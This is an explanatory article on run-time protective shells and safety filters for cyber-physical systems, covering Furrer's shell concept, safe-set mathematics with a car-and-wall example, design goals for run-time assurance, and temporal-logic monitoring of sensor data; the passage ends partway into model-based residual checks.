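# Run-time safety and security shells for self-adaptive cyber-physical systems

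## What a protective shell is and where the idea came from

A protective shell is a separate layer of software and hardware that monitors a computer-controlled physical system while it runs and can block, correct or replace the system's actions before a fault, an attack or a bad decision causes harm. Frank J. Furrer, a computer scientist at TU Dresden, gave it that name. Similar systems are called safety instrumented systems in process plants, run-time assurance in experimental aircraft and safety filters in robots. In each case, one component controls the system and a separate component can overrule it.

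### Cyber-physical and self-adaptive systems

The systems inside these shells are cyber-physical systems. In *Safety and Security of Cyber-Physical Systems*, the slides for a seminar he taught in Dresden, Furrer (2023) uses Rajeev Alur's definition of such a system as a collection of computing devices that communicate with one another and interact with the physical world through sensors and actuators, often in a feedback loop. A sensor measures something, such as a temperature or a wheel's speed, and an actuator operates something, such as a valve or a motor. In a feedback loop, the computer reads the sensor, compares the reading with a target value, adjusts the actuator to reduce the difference, and repeats, often many times a second. Water treatment plants, heart pacemakers, drones and self-driving cars all work this way. Furrer also counts the trading firm Knight Capital, whose faulty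 software lost $440 million in 28 minutes on 1 August 2012, because the money was real. This example falls well outside Alur's definition, since the firm's computers moved nothing physical.

Some of these systems are also self-adaptive, meaning that they change their own behaviour, settings or structure while running, in response to changes in themselves or their surroundings. Researchers split such a system into a managed system, which does the job, and a managing system, which observes and adapts the managed one.

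Suppose a delivery drone is 4 km from its customer and must then fly 10 km home. Its battery holds 180 watt-hours, and its operator requires it to land with at least 30. The flight plan assumed 10 watt-hours per kilometre, so the remaining 14 km would use 140 and leave 40. Then cold, gusty air raises consumption to 14 watt-hours per kilometre. The same trip would now use 196, more than the battery holds.

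The flight controller, motors and navigation are the managed system, and on their own they would continue to the customer and crash on the way back. The managing system prevents this with a cycle called the MAPE-K loop, a pattern from IBM's work on self-managing computers in the early 2000s. It monitors charge, speed and power draw, then analyses them and finds that the battery can no longer cover the trip home. It plans a route to a charging pad 3 km beyond the customer, since the 7 km flight there uses 98 watt-hours and leaves 82. It executes the plan by writing new waypoints into the flight controller. The K stands for the knowledge that all four stages share, which here is a battery model, a map of charging pads and the rule about the reserve.

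A shell is separate from the managing system, whose purpose is to deliver the parcel. The managing system can choose a bad route, for example because its map is out of date or because the straight line to the charging pad crosses a hospital's helicopter approach. A shell around the drone would check every new route, and perhaps every motor command, against rules unrelated to the delivery, and would reject or change any route that broke one. The two are easy to confuse because a shell can have the same internal design as the managing system. Furrer draws his shell as a MAPE-K loop, so a drone might carry two such loops, one that pursues the delivery and one that limits what the first may do.

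### Accidents and adversaries

Safety concerns harm that nobody intends, caused for example by a worn sensor, a programming error or an operator's mistake, while security concerns harm that an adversary intends. Furrer's slides define safety as protection against faults, errors, failures and other undesirable events, down to an acceptable level of risk to life, health, property and the environment, so somebody has to decide how much risk to tolerate. The same slides define security as the discipline of protecting information and functions from threats, with objectives such as confidentiality, integrity and availability. Furrer also uses the terms of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, to distinguish the safety of a system that works normally from the safety of one that malfunctions. A shell has to deal with both, since a drone with no broken parts can still fly into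 a crane.

One shell may serve both safety and security because physical harm comes through the same actuators whatever its cause. Furrer's slides include the case of Oldsmar, Florida. On 5 February 2021 an operator at the city's water treatment plant saw his cursor move about the screen and open the functions that control the water. In Furrer's account, an intruder raised the level of sodium hydroxide, which controls acidity in small doses but burns in large ones, to 100 times the normal amount. Oldsmar's former city manager has since blamed an employee's error. A layer that refuses any dose above a fixed limit would block the excess whether it came from an intruder, an employee's error or a software bug.

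Safety and security overlap only partly. Data theft leaves the pumps running normally, so a shell that monitors only physical behaviour would miss it. Unlike a mechanical fault such as a worn bearing, an attacker can study the shell and forge the readings it relies on. The two aims can also conflict. Cutting a suspect computer off the network is good security practice, but it is dangerous if that computer carries the brake signal.

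### Furrer's argument

Furrer makes the case for the shell most fully in *Cyber–Physical Systems: The Last Defense* (2026), a tutorial for master's students and researchers new to the field.

1. Vulnerabilities enter a system throughout its development, through weak processes, deficient tools, third-party software, poor training data or thin risk analysis.
2. More of them appear in operation. Sensors fail, attackers arrive, conditions turn up that nobody foresaw, and the parts together produce emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that no part shows on its own.
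3. Careful engineering removes many vulnerabilities but never all of them. Furrer calls this the "impossibility statement" and adapts it from the computer engineer Hermann Kopetz.
4. Every deployed system therefore contains flaws that its makers have not dealt with, and the last defence against them is a mechanism that monitors the system and intervenes while it runs.

His reasons for the third step are partly technical and partly human. Complexity, change and uncertainty, the "three devils of systems engineering", force compromises on designers. In a 2023 article he also blamed market pressure to keep costs low, and a high rate of change, which often tempts developers to skip reviews and tests. These omissions add up to what safety researchers call drift into failure. He concluded in the same article that a cyber-physical system needs a design-time architecture to keep vulnerabilities out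 as far as possible, and a run-time architecture, mainly the shell, to handle those that get through.

The impossibility statement is a generalisation from experience, not a theorem. It is hard to dispute for a car that steers by a learned vision system, but weaker for a small controller with a few hundred lines of code, where engineers can sometimes prove the properties they care about.

The fourth step is more open to objection, because a further layer will not necessarily catch the flaws that remain. A shell can help only if it does not share the flaw it is meant to catch, can observe a sign of trouble early enough to act, and has an available action that improves the situation. A shell is also a deployed system that contains a lot of software, so the impossibility statement applies to it too. Furrer accepts this, and warns that a shell adds complexity and gives attackers more targets.

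Control engineers usually say that the shell should be far simpler than the system it guards, and simple enough to verify. Furrer can only partly follow this approach. He wants machine learning in the shell because preprogrammed checks catch only the faults that somebody thought of, but a learned detector is about as hard to verify as the learned controllers it guards. He also requires safety-critical applications to use only explainable methods and safety-certified algorithms. This would reduce the problem if such algorithms were plentiful, but he lists dependable, transparent learning algorithms among the field's open challenges.

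### The reference shell

Furrer's shell follows the MAPE-K stages but wraps them around the whole system instead of its mission. The monitoring stage collects and merges information. Some comes from inside the system, namely sensor and actuator values and internal variables such as speed or position. Some describes what the system should be doing, such as specifications, policies, models, operating data and log files. In his 2023 article, Furrer gave the shell more information than the system has, including context from outside and possibly extra sensors of its own. This matters because a shell that reads only the controller's sensor will get the same false reading when that sensor breaks.

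The analysis stage has a static part and a dynamic part. The static part consists of programmed checks, for instance that an output signal stays within its permitted range. Furrer points out that cars have run such checks for decades through onboard diagnostics, and that the United States made the OBD-II version mandatory in 1996. The dynamic part is a machine-learning model of normal behaviour, which engineers train on recorded or simulated data. Much of the data has to be simulated because serious accidents are too rare to provide enough examples. The model sorts incoming data into normal values, outliers (rare but possible) and anomalies (values that should not exist). Only an anomaly triggers an intervention. Where one detector is too unreliable, several can vote.

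However, the learned part, as Furrer describes it, measures only how abnormal behaviour is, not how dangerous it is. A drone on a strange but harmless detour may look anomalous, while a risky manoeuvre that was common in the training data will look normal.

The planning stage chooses a response, again from both preprogrammed and learned information, and the execution stage carries it out. Furrer distinguishes three kinds of intervention:

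- The shell can change the control functions themselves, by blocking, altering or overriding them. His examples include an emergency stop for a train, a takeover of a ship's controls when it is on a collision course, and a speed limit of 80 km/h for a car whose antiskid control has failed.
- It can override or correct sensor and actuator values, so that a harmful input never reaches the controller or a harmful output never reaches the motor.
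- It can act on the surroundings. After an accident at a junction, the car involved could set all the traffic lights there to red.

Acting on the surroundings is unusual, because most shells in other fields act only on the machine they protect. A car could command traffic lights only if the city allowed it, and anyone who broke into the car's shell could then control the lights too.

Furrer considers intervention the riskiest phase, because an autonomous decision acts directly on the physical world and can cause the accident it was meant to prevent. He asks designers to define and implement the possible interventions with special care during development. He sees the lack of binding, comprehensive legal rules on regulation and liability as the largest obstacle to automatic intervention today.

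The shell must also collect, store and protect enough data for investigators to find the cause of an accident. Furrer suggests digital signatures to guard the records against tampering on the way to storage. He also intends the records to defend the system against unwarranted accusations and liability claims. These two purposes are slightly at odds, because a signature can show that nobody altered a record after the shell made it, but not that the manufacturer chose to record the right things.

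Furrer's slides illustrate the idea with a small sketch of a shell for an aircraft, based on the crash of Sriwijaya Air flight 182. The flight fell into the Java Sea on 9 January 2021, minutes after leaving Jakarta, and everyone on board died. Investigators found that the automatic throttle had malfunctioned and left the engines with unequal thrust, that the aircraft had tilted sharply off course, and that the pilots had not reacted in time. In Furrer's shell, two estimators take in engine and environmental data, and an assessment algorithm raises an alert. The signal was available at the time, but the shell only raises an alert, and the crew had already failed to notice that their aircraft was turning. The case seems to support Furrer's recommendation, elsewhere in the slides, to automate the response to run-time faults as far as possible.

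### From guardian angel bots to the 2026 tutorial

Furrer credits the idea to Lance Eliot, a writer on artificial intelligence, whose 2016 book proposed "AI guardian angel bots" that would watch over machine-learning systems and make them more trustworthy. Furrer kept the idea but chose a name he calls more technical and "less esoteric". He says Eliot was "presumably" first, and only in protecting a system against its own learning algorithms. The broader idea of an independent layer that can overrule a controller is decades older. Process plants had automatic shutdown systems long before 2016, and in the 1990s control engineers published the Simplex architecture, in which a simple trusted controller stands by to replace a complex one.

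The protective shell appears in Furrer's 2022 textbook, which has the same title as his seminar, and is the main subject of the 2023 article. It appears again in the April 2026 tutorial. In 2023 Furrer wanted designers to write down the desired behaviour in formal, machine-readable languages, and he listed the high degree of formalisation this requires among the shell's main difficulties. Machine learning was often added. In the 2026 tutorial machine learning is "indispensable", and the model of normal behaviour comes largely from data. This makes a shell easier to build for systems that nobody can specify completely. It also makes it harder to show what the shell guarantees, because the learned part, unlike the programmed checks that Furrer keeps beside it, does not demonstrably enforce a written rule.

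Neither version comes with test results. The 2026 tutorial has two worked examples, which Furrer labels as conceptual samples, not experiments. In one, a ship learns to avoid collisions by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, guided by rewards and penalties. Two zones surround the ship, a small one for crowded waters and a larger one for the open sea, and the software is penalized whenever another vessel or obstacle enters the zone. The international rules for preventing collisions at sea limit the courses it may choose. Training starts in simulation and continues at sea, so the shell keeps changing in service, which creates difficulties of its own.

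The ship example also makes the concept less clear, because Furrer says that the software may support or override the mariners, or steer the ship by itself. The software is a shell when it overrides the mariners, who are then the primary controller, but when it steers by itself it becomes the primary controller and the ship has no shell.

The other example concerns MIL-STD-1553, a communication standard from 1973 that military aircraft including the F-35 still use. Its designers gave little thought to attackers, and too many platforms depend on it for anyone to change it now. But its messages follow a strict timetable, so a detector can learn the normal timing and raise an alarm when deviations accumulate. The mechanism could then isolate the suspect device. This regularity makes the bus a better fit for a learned detector than a ship in traffic. Furrer reports no detection rate or false-alarm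 rate for either example.

### Seven disasters in retrospect

The closest Dresden has come to testing protective shells is a thesis that extended the method of Furrer's seminar. Under the plan in TU Dresden's *Safety and Security of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023), each of at most six participants would pick a severe accident or attack, work out its cause and identify the ignored engineering principles. The thesis student did this for seven cases and, for each, also designed a shell that might have prevented the accident or attack.

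Four of the cases are accidents: the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the massive overdoses that the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients in the 1980s, Toyota's unintended acceleration, and the crash of an Airbus A400M. The other three are attacks: the Stuxnet worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, the remote takeover of a Jeep Cherokee by security researchers, and the attack on Ukraine's power grid. The student then compared the seven shells, grouped their countermeasures, and extracted a common core.

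The resulting generic shell is again a MAPE-K loop, with a catalogue of plug-ins for particular systems and a defined role for human operators. It detects anomalies using models whose workings a person can follow: linear regression, decision trees, and nearest-neighbour methods, which compare a new reading with the most similar past ones. The student implemented part of the design, using predictive maintenance as the example, and reviewed the vulnerabilities that the shell itself introduces. The thesis also contains an "emergence matrix", which sorts the results of combining systems by whether they were expected and whether they were wanted. The shell is meant to deal with results that are both unexpected and unwanted.

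If a shell's designer works backwards from a disaster and finds data that existed before the harm and an action that was available at the time, then monitoring could in principle have prevented the disaster. If seven very different machines need similar countermeasures, a common architecture is plausible. However, seven cases are few, and because they are famous, their causes are probably unusually well documented.

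The method cannot show how often a shell would intervene unnecessarily. All seven cases ended badly, so none includes the thousands of uneventful hours in which such a nuisance activation might stop a train or take control from a pilot. The method also cannot show what Stuxnet's makers would have done if they had known about the shell. With hindsight, the designer already knows exactly which variable to watch.

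On 9 May 2015, the thrust control of three engines on an A400M failed shortly after take-off, and the aircraft crashed. According to Furrer, the data for those engines was missing after the ground crew updated the software. He proposes that a system check the integrity of all its software and configuration data at start-up, and not start if anything is wrong. Once the cause is known, that check is simpler than a shell and more certain to work. But Furrer's argument for shells rests on unknown causes, and the most serious problem is that a study of known causes cannot test it. A stronger trial would settle the shell's design using some accidents, test it on others the designer had not studied, and then run it for months on records of ordinary operation. In 2026, Furrer still listed metrics for how well such systems work as an open challenge.

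### One idea under several names

Work on run-time shells is spread across loosely connected literatures. Control engineers, logicians, software engineers and plant safety specialists arrived at similar designs for different reasons, with different vocabularies and standards of proof. Furrer's 2026 tutorial cites 91 references, including textbooks on runtime verification, but not the founding papers on Simplex and on shields. A reader who searches for "protective shell" will therefore find the work from Dresden and miss most of the mathematics and nearly all of the field experience. The table matches the main names to the parts of a shell.

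| Field | Name | Part that detects the problem | Part that acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control engineering | Simplex architecture, run-time assurance | Monitor that checks the primary controller | Simpler, verified backup controller that takes over |
| Control engineering | Safety filter | Calculation of whether a command would lead out of the safe states | The same calculation, which alters the command as little as it can |
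| Formal methods | Runtime verification | Monitor built from a formal rule | None; the monitor only reports |
| Formal methods | Runtime enforcement, shield | Enforcer that tracks the sequence of events | The same enforcer, which blocks, delays or replaces events |
| Software engineering | Protective shell | Monitor and analyse stages of a MAPE-K loop | Plan and execute stages |
| Plant safety | Safety instrumented system | Dedicated sensors and a logic unit | Valves and switches that bring the plant to a safe state |

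## Safe states and the goals a shell is designed to meet

Every shell in the table above needs a criterion for intervening before the system breaks a safety rule, because intervening afterwards is too late. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time. The tutorial defines safety by what can still happen as well as by what is happening now.

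### Permitted states and safe states

A state is a list of numbers that describes a system at one moment, such as a car's position and speed. Engineers write each safety rule as a function of the state that is negative when the system breaks the rule and zero or positive otherwise. The constraint set contains every state that obeys all the rules. For two aircraft in formation that must stay at least 30 metres apart, the function is their distance minus 30. The constraint set therefore includes states in which the wingman is 31 metres from the leader but closing too fast to turn away in time.

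A safe set C is a forward-invariant part of the constraint set, meaning that if the state x is in C at time t₀, then x(t) is in C at every later time t. A system that starts in C never breaks a rule, because C contains only permitted states.

Forward invariance depends on the controller as well as the system, so the same car can be safe with one driver and unsafe with another. A set is control invariant if at least one controller can keep the system in it without exceeding the actuators' limits. The viability kernel is the largest control invariant part of the constraint set, and no shell can achieve a larger safe set. From a state in the constraint set but outside the kernel, the system will eventually violate a constraint whatever its controller does.

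### A car approaching a wall

In a simple example, a car approaches a wall at position 0 from the left, so its position x1 is negative and its speed x2 is positive. Its acceleration u can take any value between -1 and 1 m/s², so its brakes are much weaker than a real car's. The only rule is that the car must not pass the wall, so the constraint set is every state with x1 ≤ 0.

Full braking from speed x2 takes x2 seconds and covers x2²/2 metres. The car has -x1 metres left, so it can stop in time only if x2²/2 ≤ -x1. Rearranged, this gives the safe set for a car moving towards the wall:

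h(x) = -2·x1 - x2² ≥ 0

A car that is standing still or backing away is safe anywhere in front of the wall.

At x1 = -8 the condition becomes 16 - x2² ≥ 0, so the highest safe speed is 4 m/s. A car at the same place doing 5 m/s has broken no rule, but it needs 12.5 metres to stop and has only 8. Even if it brakes fully, it hits the wall two seconds later at 3 m/s. A monitor that checked only the rule would raise no alarm until the impact.

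The set is forward invariant under full braking (u = -1) because h changes at the rate -2·x2·(1 + u), which is then zero. A car that brakes fully from the boundary therefore follows the boundary until it stops at the wall. Any weaker braking on the boundary makes h negative, so full braking is the only safe command there. A car further inside the set can briefly use any command.

The safe set also depends on how hard the car brakes. If a designer limits braking to 0.5 m/s² for the passengers' comfort, the highest safe speed at 8 metres drops from 4 m/s to about 2.8 m/s. The smaller set is still forward invariant, but it is no longer the viability kernel, which is defined using the best braking available.

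Disturbances shrink the kernel. *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (2025), a paper on controlling a body's orientation, counts a state as viable only if some control law can satisfy the constraints under every disturbance within set limits. If a slope or a tailwind can push the car forward with up to 0.2 m/s², only 0.8 m/s² of its braking is guaranteed, and the highest safe speed at 8 metres is about 3.6 m/s.

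### Computing the safe set beforehand or testing states on the move

The formula for h is an explicit safe set, meaning that an engineer works it out beforehand and the shell only has to evaluate it. Few real systems have such a short formula. The most thorough general method, reachability analysis, calculates the states from which a system can avoid breaking a rule. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a review of the field, it yields approximately the largest safe set, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A grid with 100 values per variable has 10,000 points for the car's two variables and ten million billion for an aircraft model with eight.

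Methods that need less computation look for a simple shape that provably lies inside the true set, but this excludes some safe states. Hobbs and colleagues consider a weight on a damped spring whose position and velocity must each stay between -1 and 1. Their method finds an ellipse that covers about 69 per cent of the permitted square, and they note that the largest forward invariant set is bigger. A shell built on the ellipse would sometimes intervene unnecessarily.

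An implicit safe set is defined by a simulation test instead of a formula. The designer supplies a backup controller, a time horizon, and a small backup set that the system is known never to leave under that controller. At each step, the shell simulates the backup manoeuvre over the horizon on a model of the system. A state counts as safe if the simulated path breaks no rule and ends in the backup set. Because the backup controller can then keep the system in that set, simulating a few seconds of motion can be enough to show that a state is safe for all future time.

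*Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (Van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025) applies this to the same car and wall. The backup command is full braking, and the backup set contains every state in which the car is in front of the wall and either stationary or backing away. In simulation, a car that starts 8 metres from the wall at 3.9 m/s stops after 7.6 metres, so its starting state is safe. At 5 m/s from the same distance, the car passes the wall after two seconds, so that starting state is unsafe.

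The horizon also affects which states the shell accepts as safe. With a horizon of three seconds, the car at 3.9 m/s is still rolling towards the wall when the simulation ends, so the shell has to treat a safe state as unsafe. With a horizon of zero, only the backup set would count as safe, and the car could never approach the wall.

Longer horizons take more computation. Many safety filters also compute how the path shifts with the starting state. According to van Wijk and colleagues, a shell that does this must solve n + n² differential equations for a system with n state variables, which makes 6 for the car and 72 for the eight-variable aircraft. In a simulated highway test in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026), one such filter took an average of 28 milliseconds per decision, with a new decision due every 50 milliseconds.

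In return, the implicit method adapts more easily to change. If an obstacle moves or the vehicle takes on a load, the shell can update its simulation, whereas an explicit set may have to be recalculated from scratch.

Model errors matter more as the horizon grows, because the simulated path drifts away from the real one. Van Wijk, Coogan and colleagues (2024), in *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, bound the drift after τ seconds by (ξ/L)·(e^(Lτ) - 1), where ξ is the largest disturbance and L measures how quickly nearby paths can separate. For the braking car, where L is 1, a disturbance of up to 0.1 m/s² gives a bound of 5.4 after four seconds, but the car's predicted position can be wrong by at most 0.8 metres. A shell that based its margin on the general bound would unnecessarily give up much of its safe set. The paper therefore recommends tighter bounds where the system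 allows them, for instance when the backup manoeuvre draws neighbouring paths together.

The shell also checks the simulated path only at separate instants, so it can miss violations between them. *SafeSpace* (2026) points out that the set that passes these checks is larger than the true implicit set and can include unsafe states. A further margin prevents this. For a car that never exceeds 4 m/s and a simulation with steps of 0.1 seconds, the formula in the 2024 paper gives a margin of about 0.2 metres.

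Designers can combine the two approaches. Computing a larger backup set beforehand shortens the simulation the shell has to run during operation. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) enlarges the backup set offline for the car-and-wall type of system, then runs the usual simulation towards it. Nearly all the computation can happen offline for simple machines, but more of it has to happen during operation as the number of variables grows.

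### Five design goals and how to test them

A shell's main goal is to keep the system in the safe set, but a shell designed only for this goal could keep the car parked forever. Hobbs and colleagues add four other properties, and a designer can test for all five.

1. The shell keeps the system safe. To test this, start the system in many different safe states, make the primary controller push towards a violation as hard as it can, and check that the system breaks no rule. In flight tests reported by Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, a pilot did this by deliberately flying a modified F-16 at an altitude floor, a ceiling and an invisible fence.
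2. It always leaves itself a safe next move, a property called viability. The test is to take every state that the shell permits and confirm that some command within the actuators' limits leads to another permitted state. A shell that lets the car do 5 m/s at 8 metres fails.
3. It leaves harmless behaviour alone. Run the system normally and record how often the shell intervenes, how much it changes the commands, and how far from danger it acts. For Auto GCAS, which pulls F-16s out of dives towards the ground, engineers measured when pilots themselves felt they had to pull up. They counted an activation as justified if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.
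4. Its interventions break no other rule, which Hobbs and colleagues call innocuity. Here the designer lists the system's other rules and operating modes and checks every intervention against each of them. Full braking saves the car from the wall but may put it under the lorry behind. Auto GCAS must not start its manoeuvre during aerial refuelling.
5. It detects its own failures. Disconnect a sensor, freeze a reading or stop one of the shell's programs, and check that the shell reports the fault and does not act on the bad data. Common mechanisms are a regular "heartbeat" signal from each component and a check that readings are plausible. Without them, a failed navigation unit could make a collision-avoidance system roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

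### Where the goals conflict

Safety margins cause nuisance activations, because every allowance for wind, delay or a poor model makes the shell intervene further from the danger, and some of the extra interventions are unnecessary. The F-16 shell began blending the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre relatively far above the altitude floor. When the pilot kept pushing against the limit, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down. Singletary and colleagues could have damped this motion by giving the backup more authority, but chose to leave the pilot more control.

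Too many nuisance activations can in turn reduce safety. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, and its developers ranked doing no harm and not interfering above preventing collisions. Nuisance activations matter less for a lift door, because reopening unnecessarily takes a few seconds, while closing on somebody can injure them.

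An easy way to ensure viability, meaning that a safe next move always exists, is to rely on a few manoeuvres that engineers have verified beforehand. Pilots also find these easier to trust. But the shell then judges every state by whether those manoeuvres would work, even if the primary controller would have kept the system safe by other means. Kim and colleagues call this "safety evaluation on backup" and measured its effect in simulation.

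In one of their tests, a robot had to cross a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway swept through at twice the robot's top speed. The backup manoeuvre was to retreat into a side pocket. One filter kept the robot within its implicit safe set and left the primary controller's command unchanged on 28.8 per cent of steps. Another accepted a command only if the retreat would still work one step later, and left 55.3 per cent unchanged. Both filters kept sending the robot back to the pocket, and it never reached its goal. A third filter, called gatekeeper, searched up to ten seconds ahead for a moment at which the retreat would work. It left 87.5 per cent of commands unchanged, and the robot reached the goal.

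These are averages over five simulated trials in which the robot's model was exact. Looking further ahead makes the filter depend more on its predictions, so some of gatekeeper's advantage might disappear on a real robot with a less accurate model. Still, the comparison suggests that the choice of safety test greatly affects nuisance activations, even when the backup manoeuvre stays the same.

Of the shell's goals, failure detection conflicts most directly with safety. Auto GCAS does not intervene if a subsystem it relies on has failed. This is reasonable when a pilot is flying, because the pilot can still control the aircraft. But when a shell protects against an unverified learned controller, switching itself off removes the only protection. The shell could instead stop the machine whenever it detects a fault in itself, but then even a loose cable would cause a nuisance activation.

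### What the guarantee assumes

A proof that a shell keeps a system in its safe set does not depend on how good the primary controller is. It holds for a careless driver or a neural network, and engineers need not repeat it when the primary controller changes, which makes the approach attractive for systems that change their own behaviour. But the proof does depend on the physical side of the system. If the car is at the edge of its safe set, 8 metres from the wall at 4 m/s, and its brakes are weaker than the proof assumes, it will hit the wall even if the shell brakes fully at exactly the right moment.

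| Assumption | How it might fail | Speed at the wall |
|---|---|---|
| The model is correct | The brakes deliver 0.8 m/s² instead of 1 | 1.8 m/s |
| Disturbances stay within their bounds | The shell allowed for no wind, and a tailwind adds 0.1 m/s² | 1.3 m/s |
| The state is known | The car is half a metre closer to the wall than its sensor reports | 1.0 m/s |
| The actuators work | The brakes fail completely | 4.0 m/s |

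The F-16 tests include a mild case of the first failure. The shell had to keep the load on the pilot between 0.2 and 4 g. It never commanded a load outside that range, but the measured load briefly passed the limits by fractions of a g because the real actuators behave in a more complicated way than the simple lag in the model. The model also treated the aircraft as a point and left out wind. Singletary and colleagues report success at all 14 test points and attribute the overshoots to their choice of model. They suggest adding a margin to the commanded load or using a more detailed actuator model.

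A designer can prepare for the worst-case disturbance at all times, but this shrinks the safe set. Van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, instead estimate the disturbance during operation and allow only for the error in the estimate. If a disturbance can reach 0.2 m/s² but changes by at most 0.02 m/s² each second, an estimator that responds within about a second eventually reduces the error to 0.02 m/s². The designer still has to know both limits in advance, and the estimator in the paper's main example assumes that the state is known perfectly.

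No safety margin protects against actuator failure, because the safe set is defined by what the actuators can do. For example, a shell that stops a car with the same brakes the driver uses cannot protect against brake failure, even if its designers calculated h carefully.

The proof also covers only systems that start inside the safe set, so designers still need a plan for a car that a gust or a bad reading has put outside it. At 8 metres and 5 m/s a crash is certain, but full braking cuts the impact speed from 5 m/s to 3 m/s and the impact energy by 64 per cent. Hobbs and colleagues caution that moving the system back towards its safe set does not always do the least damage.

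## How a shell detects faults, attacks and dangerous states

The car in the previous section can stop within 8 metres only if it is doing 4 m/s or less. At 5 m/s, the formula for its safe set gives h = -9, and a shell with correct position and speed readings can detect the danger with one line of arithmetic. If the speed sensor is stuck at 3 m/s, the formula gives h = 7 and the shell lets the car drive on. A monitor therefore has to assess both how dangerous a state is and whether the sensor readings are credible.

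A shell's monitors detect faults, attacks and dangerous states by comparing observations with a reference. The reference can be a rule that an engineer wrote, the prediction of a physical model, or a pattern of normal behaviour that software has learned from data, and each kind misses different problems.

### Checks against a written rule

The simplest monitors apply a rule to sensor readings and output a verdict. *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schwenger, 2020) gives examples for aircraft in RTLola, a language for writing such rules over data streams. A range check raises an alarm if the altitude is negative. A rate check requires between 9 and 11 barometer readings per second. A cross-check compares two measurements of speed and raises an alarm if they differ by more than 5 units three times in a row. Of these, only the cross-check would catch a sensor stuck at a plausible value, and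 even the cross-check fails if both sensors ice up together.

Even a rule this simple can miss the fault it describes. A barometer might deliver 3 readings in the first half of one second and 7 in the second half, then 7 and 3 in the two halves of the next second. A monitor that counts once a second finds 10 each time, although the second that begins halfway through contains 14. Schwenger accepts such gaps to limit memory use. To enforce a rule that every request must be answered within a second, a monitor has to store the arrival time of each request, and the number of requests has no limit. RTLola rejects such rules and offers approximations whose memory needs engineers can calculate before take-off.

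Rules can cover a system's communications as well as its sensors. Khan and Tomić's *Securing Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a water network in which three level sensors and three valves share a radio channel. Each device has its own 10-millisecond slot, so all readings must reach the controller within 30 milliseconds, and all commands must reach the valves within another 30. The monitor checks these deadlines and the controller's calculations, so it can detect interference that only delays messages, but it may miss false data that arrives on time.

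### Rules about time

Many safety rules allow a brief lapse if the system recovers quickly. Engineers often write these rules in signal temporal logic, which adds time limits to ordinary logic. The symbol □ means "at every moment in this interval" and ◇ means "at some moment in this interval". For a drone at altitude h, the rule

□[0,3] ( h < 30 → ◇[0,2] h ≥ 35 )

means that, at every moment in the next three seconds, if the drone is below 30 metres it must climb to at least 35 within two seconds.

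A monitor can output a number for such a rule instead of a plain yes or no. This number, the robustness, is positive if the system obeyed the rule and negative if it broke it, and its size measures by how much. Koll, Rosulek and Abbas (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic*, give the usual definition, in which "at every moment" takes the smallest value in the interval and "at some moment" takes the largest. "If A then B" means the same as "not A, or B", and "or" takes the larger of two values. With one altitude reading per second, the calculation is:

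| Second | Altitude (m) | Altitude minus 30 | Highest altitude from now to 2 s later, minus 35 | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 33 | 3 | -2 | 3 |
| 2 | 27 | -3 | -2 | -2 |
| 3 | 26 | -4 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 33 | | | |
| 5 | 36 | | | |

The smallest value in the last column is -2, so the drone broke the rule by 2 metres. At second 2 it was too low and had until second 4 to reach 35 metres, but reached only 33 metres.

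The rule looks five seconds ahead, so a monitor that waits for all the data gives its verdict at second 5. *MSTLO* (Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that can also calculate, after every reading, the range in which the final value must lie. For the drone, this range is -4 to 3 at second 3 and narrows to exactly -2 at second 4, one second before the delayed verdict. In the paper's benchmark of a similarly nested rule on a laptop, calculating the range took 469 microseconds per reading, compared with 0.29 for the delayed value.

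A monitor cannot report a missed deadline until the deadline has passed. Thomsen and colleagues also monitored a simulated incubator for growing tempeh, with a rule that gave the heater 360 seconds to restore the temperature after a drop. When they simulated an open lid, the monitor correctly reported a violation, though a violation of this rule is certain only after the 360 seconds have passed. That delay may be acceptable for tempeh, but Fisman and Sudit (2025) argue in *Runtime Consultants* that in many systems an alert about a broken rule comes after the harm.

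One remedy is to write rules only about the present and the past. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) points out that a monitor can evaluate such rules without predicting anything. The car's condition h ≥ 0 is one example. Its formula already includes the stopping distance, so a shell that triggers at a small positive h to allow for its own delay still has time to brake.

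Sensor noise can also cause a monitor to miss a violation. Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues (2026), in *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise*, consider a warehouse robot whose distance sensor has an unknown but constant calibration error and a smaller random error on each reading. Their live monitor calculates the range of positions the robot could be in and raises an alarm when more than 65 per cent of that range lies outside the permitted area. On one path, two readings were suspicious but neither passed the 65 per cent threshold, so the monitor raised no alarm. An analysis of the whole recording proved that the robot had left the permitted area. It could have been inside the area at one point only if the calibration error was positive, and the other reading ruled that out. To draw this conclusion live, the monitor would have to keep its equations for every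 past reading, so its memory use would grow without limit.

### Comparison with a physical model

A monitor that also receives the commands sent to the actuators can predict what the sensors should read next. For example, if a valve opens, the water level in the tank should rise. The difference between the reading and the prediction is the residual, and a large residual means something is wrong with a sensor, an actuator, the controller or the model.

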